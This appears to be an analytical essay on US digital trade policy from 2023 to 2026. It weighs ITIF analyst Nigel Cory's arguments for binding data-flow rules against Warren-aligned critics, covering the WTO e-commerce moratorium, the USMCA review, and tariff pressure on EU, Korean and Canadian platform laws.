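Cory says India and Indonesia passed privacy laws without strict localization requirements "in no small part due to American advocacy". ITIF's *Joe Biden's Failures on Trade Benefit China* (2023) reproduces the quotation from *The Economist*.

India's 2023 law allows personal data to go to any country that the government has not restricted, but it leaves stricter rules for particular sectors in place, including the central bank's requirement to store payments data in India. Three years before the law passed, The Diplomat's *The Retreat of the Data Localization Brigade* (2020) described India, Indonesia and Vietnam as already softening their demands for local data storage. American pressure may have contributed to that retreat, but so may local companies that wanted cheaper foreign services. To show that diplomacy caused the change,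 Cory would need evidence from inside those governments, such as officials' accounts or successive drafts of the laws.

He similarly credits the Trump administration with winning commitments from Indonesia on personal data and customs duties. But by January 2026 he was complaining that Indonesia was trying to "backslide" on them.

### The moratorium on customs duties

The argument over revenue has centered on the WTO e-commerce moratorium, a promise that members first made in 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. Members had to renew it periodically, and nobody could enforce it through WTO dispute settlement. They also never agreed on what "electronic transmissions" meant. Jose (2026), in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, another IISD paper, describes three interpretations, which would have these effects:

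| What the moratorium covers | Could a government tax a film download at the border? | Could it tax a cloud subscription? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the signal | Yes, on the film's value | Yes |
| Goods that once had a physical form | No | Yes |
| The signal and all its content | No | No |

Developing countries have become more concerned about lost revenue as digital trade has grown. A country that collected a 10 percent duty on $50 million of imported discs and books would lose $5 million a year if customers switched to downloads. Jose notes that most of the claimed loss, however, is money that governments have never collected but would like to raise from foreign digital services.

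Rashmi Banga, an economist at the UN's trade and development agency, calculated in 2019 that the moratorium cost governments about $10 billion a year in potential revenue, nearly all of it in developing countries. In the same year the European Centre for International Political Economy, a free-trade think tank in Brussels, estimated that India would lose 49 times as much in GDP as it would collect in duties. The first figure measures government revenue and the second compares that revenue with the effect on the whole economy, so they do not contradict each other. A duty could raise revenue and still do more harm than good by making software more expensive for the businesses that use it.

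Customs officers would also struggle to collect the duties, because they would have to decide when a download enters the country, what it is worth and where it came from. Supporters of the moratorium therefore recommend consumption taxes, which apply to domestic and foreign services alike. This is a good answer for countries with working tax systems, but Jose points out that many developing countries lack them.

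Governments could also tax digital companies' revenue, but the United States has threatened tariffs on countries that do. Cory counts it as a success that India removed its digital services tax and that Pakistan exempted American firms. Governments can still tax consumption, but advocates of sovereignty have reason to complain that the United States opposes both taxes aimed at foreign digital companies.

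### The lapse in Yaoundé and what followed

Cory wants a permanent ban on these duties because companies could then plan around it. The United States proposed one before the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, then offered to accept an extension of the current moratorium to the end of 2030. Brazil and Turkey wanted a two-year extension. According to USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), 164 members accepted the longer extension before those two countries blocked it. Jose describes a disagreement over length in which both sides had shifted their positions. India and South Africa, long the moratorium's best-known skeptics, no longer insisted that it expire.

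The moratorium lapsed at the end of the conference. It had also lapsed after failed conferences in 1999 and 2003, and members later revived it. Turkey said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension, but Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the General Council, the WTO's main decision-making body between conferences, again failed to restore the moratorium in October. The lapse ends a political commitment but does not itself impose customs duties, and the practical difficulties make such duties unlikely to spread quickly.

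In May, 23 WTO members pledged not to charge the duties on one another. A larger group of 67 has adopted an Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which came out of the Joint Statement Initiative (JSI), a negotiation among some WTO members. The agreement bans the duties among its parties, on the broadest of the three interpretations, and the ban is meant to be permanent.

The agreement includes much less of what Cory wants on data. Negotiators left out rules on data transfers and localization because they could not agree, particularly after the United States withdrew its support for such rules in 2023. The agreement instead requires each party to have a legal framework for protecting personal data, which it can provide in several ways. Developing countries that join would give up customs duties on electronic transmissions but could still require data to be stored locally.

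The agreement's legal status is still disputed. Adding it to the WTO's rules requires consensus, which the group lacks, so in March its members announced interim arrangements to apply it among themselves. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that Pakistan accepted the substance but objected to the group's use of WTO staff and institutions without the other members' consent. India warned that this could set a precedent.

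The United States has taken their side on this point. In October it argued that the WTO's director-general had no authority to act as the agreement's depositary, the official who receives ratifications. The EU defended her. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026) reports that the proposal to add the agreement to WTO rules was still blocked. Cory had urged Congress in April to send American negotiators back to the WTO talks with a clear position on data flows, but his government is instead contesting the standing of the only agreement those talks have produced.

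### Commitments that are hard to undo

The United States has meanwhile sought digital commitments from one country at a time, signing trade agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia in October 2025. Rethink Trade interprets the agreements' data-flow obligations as binding only Malaysia and Cambodia. Malaysia, for example, would have to let data go to the United States, while the United States could still restrict transfers to Malaysia.

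The two agreements are part of a wider pattern. Jose cites Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation and has studied American tariff deals with nine partners. It found that the United States sought digital commitments by threatening higher tariffs on other trade, rather than by offering to open its own market. Several of the deals permanently ban customs duties on electronic transmissions.

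A permanent promise matters more when the text has no exceptions. Trade treaties usually contain some, even if they are hard to use. Jose warns that countries joining the 23-member pledge or some of the American deals may be giving up even these exceptions. A government that later needed the revenue might have to break its promise and risk new tariffs on its exports.

Cory's argument for predictability has some merit, since investors gain from rules that governments cannot easily reverse. But it better supports duties that bind both sides, because a Malaysian software company gains little certainty from an agreement that leaves the United States free to cut off its data.

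## Which side has shaped trade policy since 2023?

Cory's critics got what they wanted in October 2023, when the Biden administration withdrew its support for USMCA-style data and source-code rules at the WTO. Since 2025 the Trump administration has pressed other governments to drop digital taxes and platform laws, something Cory's side also wanted. But it has relied mainly on tariffs, and there has been little progress under either president toward Cory's central aim of enforceable rules that countries share.

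### Warren's report and the ITIF rebuttal

The dispute began over the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework (IPEF), a pact the Biden administration was negotiating with mostly Asian countries. Early plans for the pact included protection for cross-border data flows. In May 2023, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office used previously undisclosed emails in *Big Tech's Big Con* (2023) to argue that technology companies were steering the talks through former officials they had hired. The accompanying release, *New Investigative Report from Senator Warren Reveals Big Tech's Insider Influence* (2023), cites Michael Punke, a former US ambassador to the WTO who had moved to Amazon. In June 2021, the office of Katherine Tai, the US trade representative, asked when Punke could meet her "in your personal capacity", and the emails planning that meeting went on to cover substantive trade issues.

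The emails are good evidence that the companies had access to officials, and Warren's office says the officials acted on some of the companies' concerns. But within six months USTR had abandoned the rules the companies were lobbying for.

ITIF published its rebuttal, *The Administration Should Disregard Progressives' Unfair Attacks on Its Digital Trade Agenda*, later in May. Cory and Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, wrote it, according to CSIS's *Affirming Globalization While Trying to Kill It*. They were responding to an April 2023 letter from Warren and six colleagues, not to the report, so they did not discuss the emails.

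The letter warned that a ban on discrimination against foreign digital products would let companies attack competition laws merely because the largest firms are American. Cory and Atkinson replied that equal treatment is a basic principle of the WTO. They said the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which puts special duties on the largest platforms, used criteria "tailored to target just American firms". This was overstated, because the first companies the European Commission named under the DMA, in September 2023, included ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, alongside five American companies. A law can still discriminate in practice if its thresholds catch mostly foreign firms, and the two sides have never agreed on when a size threshold becomes discrimination.

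Cory and Atkinson were franker about policy space than many defenders of the rules. They conceded that trade agreements limit the laws a country may pass and said this was the point of having them. They also accused Warren's group of an "end run" because, after failing to pass antitrust bills in Congress, it wanted foreign governments to restrain the same companies. Two months earlier, *Economic Liberties Investigation Reveals Big Tech’s Ploy* (2023), from Rethink Trade's parent organization, had made the opposite charge, that companies were using trade deals to preempt laws Congress was considering. Both charges have some force, since a trade agreement can limit what Congress may do later, and a European law can change how an American company behaves when Congress has declined to act.

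One of the rebuttal's examples is wrong. Cory and Atkinson write that the WTO struck down a Danish ban on canned beer from the early 1990s. The WTO dates from 1995, and the European Court of Justice ruled on Denmark's drinks-container rules in 1988, upholding the core deposit-and-return system.

### The reversal of October 2023

In October 2023 USTR withdrew American support for WTO proposals to protect data flows and source code, ban data localization and stop discrimination against digital products. It had already postponed work on the digital part of IPEF.

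Warren's report was at most one cause. Propp notes in *Transatlantic Digital Trade Protections* (2024) that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had warned USTR in March 2023 that the IPEF chapter could hamper antitrust enforcement. The more ambitious American proposals had also failed to win wide support at the WTO, so the United States lost little in the negotiations by giving them up.

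Tai said that Congress and regulators had not yet settled their own policies on data and AI, and that writing binding rules first would be "massive malpractice" and "probably committing policy suicide". ITIF replied that governments routinely negotiate before their domestic law is complete, citing the data privacy framework that the Biden administration agreed with the EU without a national privacy law. The comparison is weak, because that framework rests on a presidential order and a European Commission decision, and either side can withdraw its part. Tai was worried about treaty terms that a later Congress could not change alone. ITIF is more persuasive on discrimination, since a country can promise to treat foreign companies equally before it decides what its AI law will require.

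In November, Cory and Samm Sacks, a scholar of Chinese technology policy, replied in Lawfare with *China Gains as U.S. Abandons Digital Policy Negotiations*. They concede that American politicians often invoke China with little justification but say the comparison is fair here. The United States had treated free data flows as the norm and restrictions as exceptions, while China wanted governments to approve flows under local law first. By asking for more policy space, they argue, USTR moved toward the Chinese position and lost its standing to object when other countries required data to be stored locally.

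Cory and Sacks's evidence that other countries would follow Washington consists mainly of two reactions. A Chinese technology expert wrote approvingly on WeChat about legitimate policy objectives, and an Indian think tank predicted a "worldwide reassessment" of e-commerce policy. Neither reaction is evidence that a government changed a law. Cory and Sacks also report that China was loosening its own transfer controls at the time to attract investment, which suggests that economic pressure can matter more than Washington's example. They predicted that localization would accelerate, but Cory's count of 144 measures dates from 2021, so it can't be used to test that prediction.

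Cory's familiar point about small firms is stronger here. If large cloud companies can afford extra data centers and smaller competitors can't, dropping the rules was a poor way to restrain the largest firms.

The decision split the Democrats. In *Wyden Statement on Ambassador Tai’s Decision to Abandon Digital Trade Leadership*, Ron Wyden, then chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, called it "a win for China, plain and simple" and complained of "virtually zero consultation" with Congress. Warren and 11 other lawmakers thanked Biden and Tai in a November letter, described in *Warren, Schakowsky Lead 10 Lawmakers Commending Biden Administration for Countering Big Tech* (2023). They also asked for new treaty language that would protect regulators' powers and serve as the American model in every later negotiation. The administration dropped the old text but never adopted such a model.

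The US administration was divided over the decision. According to Propp, the State Department's ambassador for digital policy told senators that he had learned of it from the press and that his department still favored free data flows.

A Wilson Center commentary attributes the lack of source-code and localization rules in the later WTO agreement to the absence of American leadership. That is plausible for a modest version of the rules, since the EU and others supported some limits on localization, but less plausible for the full USMCA text, which had too little support even while the United States was pushing it.

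### American limits on data transfers

Four months after the reversal, Biden ordered limits on sales of Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries. The resulting Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, covers "bulk" data, such as genetic data on more than 100 people or health records on more than 10,000. Companies may not sell such data to buyers in "countries of concern", which include China and Russia, and need security safeguards before they let vendors or employees there handle it. An American data broker that sells to a buyer in any other foreign country must forbid the buyer to resell the data to a country of concern.

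The resale condition helps the critics' case. A condition on what a Mexican buyer may do with American data would probably count as a restriction under Article 19.11 of USMCA. The United States accepted that article in 2020 with no limit on where data could go, but by 2025 administrations of both parties wanted such a limit. That makes Tai's argument for settling domestic policy first look stronger.

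However, the rule does not show that the clause would have blocked the policy, because USMCA's security exception would probably cover it. The rule also targets named adversaries, so it is weak evidence of how a panel would treat an ordinary privacy or competition law.

Cory was wary of such limits before the rule existed. In an April 2024 article, summarized in ITIF's *Nigel Cory*, he accepted the aim of keeping American data from adversaries but asked the government for evidence that China was exploiting it. In another piece that month, he warned against judging cloud providers by nationality alone. His position is consistent in principle, since he treats free data flows as the default and asks any government, including his own, to justify exceptions.

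Cory has more trouble with the security exception. He and Sacks criticize Beijing for seeking a "broad, self-judging exception for national security", yet USMCA contains one too, and Washington would need it to defend the Justice Department rule. They may trust the United States to use the exception more honestly than China would, but if a treaty includes it, every member can use it.

### Tariff pressure on other countries' laws

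The Trump administration objects to many of the same foreign laws as Cory but has mostly challenged them country by country. In April 2025 USTR published a list of ten "unfair digital trade practices". The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) noted that the list included the DMA and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content. Unlike USMCA, the administration's tariff threats do not need approval from Congress.

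| Measure | Position in late 2026 | Does it limit US law? |
|---|---|---|
| USMCA digital chapter | In force until 2036, not renewed | Yes |
| US proposals at the WTO | Withdrawn in 2023 | They would have |
| South Korea's pledge on digital services | Made in November 2025 | No |
| Tariff threats over EU digital laws | Renewed in October 2026 | No |

This answers one of the critics' original objections, that the rules would restrict American regulators, but it strengthens another, because a country under tariff threat has no public policy exception to invoke and no panel to hear its defense. Rethink Trade makes the related complaint that the American deals with Malaysia and Cambodia are one-sided.

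Public Citizen's *Map* counts hundreds of digital regulations in more than 60 jurisdictions that industry groups asked USTR to list as trade barriers in 2026. The group previously counted more than 100 policies in over 45 jurisdictions. The map records industry requests, so it is better evidence of lobbying than of what Washington then demanded. In *Warren Presses Trade Ambassador Greer on Trump Admin Special Favors* (2026), Warren accused the administration itself of using tariffs to help technology companies escape foreign safety rules.

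The EU has resisted so far. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reports that in June 2026 Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on imports from EU countries planning new digital services taxes. That month the European Parliament approved a trade deal with the United States by 440 votes to 151. But the vote did not settle the future of the EU's platform laws, as Stan (2026) points out in *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*.

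In July the EU fined Google, and the US Trade Representative (USTR) said the fine created uncertainty for the EU-US trade deal (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026). Members of Congress had just asked for an investigation of the EU's platform laws under Section 301, which lets the United States impose tariffs over unfair foreign practices (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026). Trump then announced an investigation and accused the EU of "robbing" American companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*).

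By October the US government was again refusing to lower tariffs on European steel and other goods unless the EU softened its enforcement of the DMA, according to a POLITICO report quoted by the digital rights campaigner Penfrat (2026). The European Commission declined to comment. In November the Commission proposed another law on online services, the Digital Fairness Act, which ITIF soon criticized. The threats have kept European steel exporters under higher tariffs, but they have not stopped the EU from fining American companies or drafting new laws.

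### The January 2026 hearing and South Korea

South Korea made a concession in a November 2025 trade deal, promising not to impose "unnecessary barriers" concerning digital services, but its legislature kept considering bills on large platforms. The bills came up at a House trade subcommittee hearing on January 13, 2026, where Cory testified that digital barriers reduce the money American companies have for research.

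*Four Key Moments* (2026), an account by the Republican majority of the House Ways and Means Committee, includes Cory's exchange with Representative Carol Miller. She asked whether Korea was trying to squeeze American firms out of its market and whether this raised national security concerns. Cory said Korea should be among America's closest digital trade allies but had "a frustrating list of issues" and kept adding to it. He said one bill on networks "may be problematic" and another on platforms could worsen the Korea Fair Trade Commission's treatment of American firms. In the published exchange, he did not accuse Korea of trying to drive them out or address the security question. He wanted Congress to press the administration to turn Korea's promises into "real, tangible, enforceable rules", which suggests that he does not think pledges won by tariff threats are enough.

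The Democrats at the hearing talked mostly about tariffs. EY's *Ways and Means Subpanel holds digital trade hearing* (2026) reports that Linda Sánchez, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, questioned holding the hearing while Trump's tariffs were affecting the economy. Brendan Boyle and others said the tariffs had raised consumer prices. But Sánchez also said her party had long opposed digital services taxes "and other discriminatory measures". EY's short summary records no Democrat making Warren's case against digital trade rules, and the party's trade specialists in the House sounded closer to Wyden than to her.

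In October, ITIF returned to the subject of Korea in its filing for USTR's next annual report on trade barriers. Balbontin and Nagrath (2026) say in the filing, *Comments of ITIF*, that the Korean commission's average penalty on American firms between 2016 and 2025 was 21 times the average for Korean firms, and that the gap remains when they leave out cases about abuse of market dominance. The commission answered that Korean law bases fines on "related sales", meaning sales connected to the violation. ITIF replied that this did little to rebut the evidence of bias, but the commission's point matters a good deal. If an American company has $2 billion in related sales and a Korean company has $100 million, a 2 percent fine is $40 million for the American company and $2 million for the Korean one, a 20-fold difference without any bias. Comparing fines as a share of related sales would be a much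 better test of bias.

The rest of the filing shows how far ITIF has shifted its attention from data flows to platform regulation. Balbontin and Nagrath count $21.7 billion in foreign fines on American technology companies from 2018 to July 2026. They want USTR to list "non-tariff attacks", meaning laws that look neutral but fall almost entirely on American firms. One example is a Brazilian bill that would cover companies with more than about $900 million in revenue in Brazil or $9 billion worldwide. The Brazilian government expects it to apply to five to ten companies, mostly American. If talks with the EU fail, they recommend a focused Section 301 investigation, with remedies narrow enough to avoid damaging the wider relationship.

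The Computer & Communications Industry Association published *2026 Trade Barriers for Digital Exports* the day before ITIF's filing appeared. The association also sent its own comments to USTR. Public Citizen built its map from filings like these.

### Canada and the USMCA review

USMCA required its three members to decide on July 1, 2026 whether to extend the agreement for another 16 years. The United States refused, according to AFP's *US refuses to extend North America trade pact in current form* (2026). Mendoza's *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (2026) explains that the agreement remains in force until 2036, with yearly reviews. Its clauses on data flows, localization and source code therefore still bind all three countries.

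Washington refused for reasons other than those clauses. Jamieson Greer, Trump's trade representative, told Global News for *U.S. flags concerns over Canada’s ties to China* that Beijing could use Canada as a back door into the American market. The decision is still awkward for Cory's side, because an administration that shares its dislike of foreign digital barriers has put an end date on the treaty chapter Cory's side most wants to copy. Rethink Trade, which wants the agreement rewritten, has published its own proposal for the review.

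Digital policy mattered more in separate tariff talks with Canada. On August 18 Greer said a coming deal would include "digital trade alignment", without explaining the phrase. The talks collapsed three days later. Appleton (2026), a Canadian trade lawyer, writes in *They Already Had Almost Everything* that the United States wanted Canada to stop making streaming services pay toward Canadian programming and to repeal a rule requiring them to display it prominently.

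Canada had largely conceded the first demand. In May its broadcasting regulator had set the payment at 15 percent of large foreign services' Canadian revenue, but within two weeks the government ordered a review and promised about $600 million a year in public money instead. Canada refused the second demand. Janice Charette, its chief negotiator, said that on the final night "the Americans were still asking for us to remove those provisions". American officials have disputed the Canadian account, and Appleton accepts that goods such as steel and cars were the larger part of the negotiation. New American duties took effect just after midnight. Rethink Trade blamed both leaders in an August post about "Trump's Narcissism" and "Carney's Ego". Mendoza reports that by November the United States was taxing about $20 billion of Canadian goods at 50 percent.

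USMCA has an exemption that lets Canada protect its cultural industries. In *U.S. won’t drop digital issues in trade talks* (Karadeglija, 2026), Steve Verheul, Canada's former chief trade negotiator, says the United States may automatically retaliate if Canada uses it. He adds that governments struggle to write platform laws that do not look discriminatory, because so many of the largest companies are American. Warren's letter described the same difficulty in 2023, and Cory's side has offered no clear test for telling a law that only looks discriminatory from a protectionist one.

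Beyond streaming, a group representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple has complained about Canadian copyright protections and the Online News Act, which makes large platforms bargain with publishers over payment for news, Collins (2026) reports in *Big tech sent a wish list to U.S. trade negotiators*. On November 22 Greer said a deal with Canada was close (Global News, *‘We are close,’ to deal with Canada, Trump’s trade representative says*). If Canada gives up its prominence rule in that deal, tariffs will have secured a concession that USMCA's digital chapter did not.
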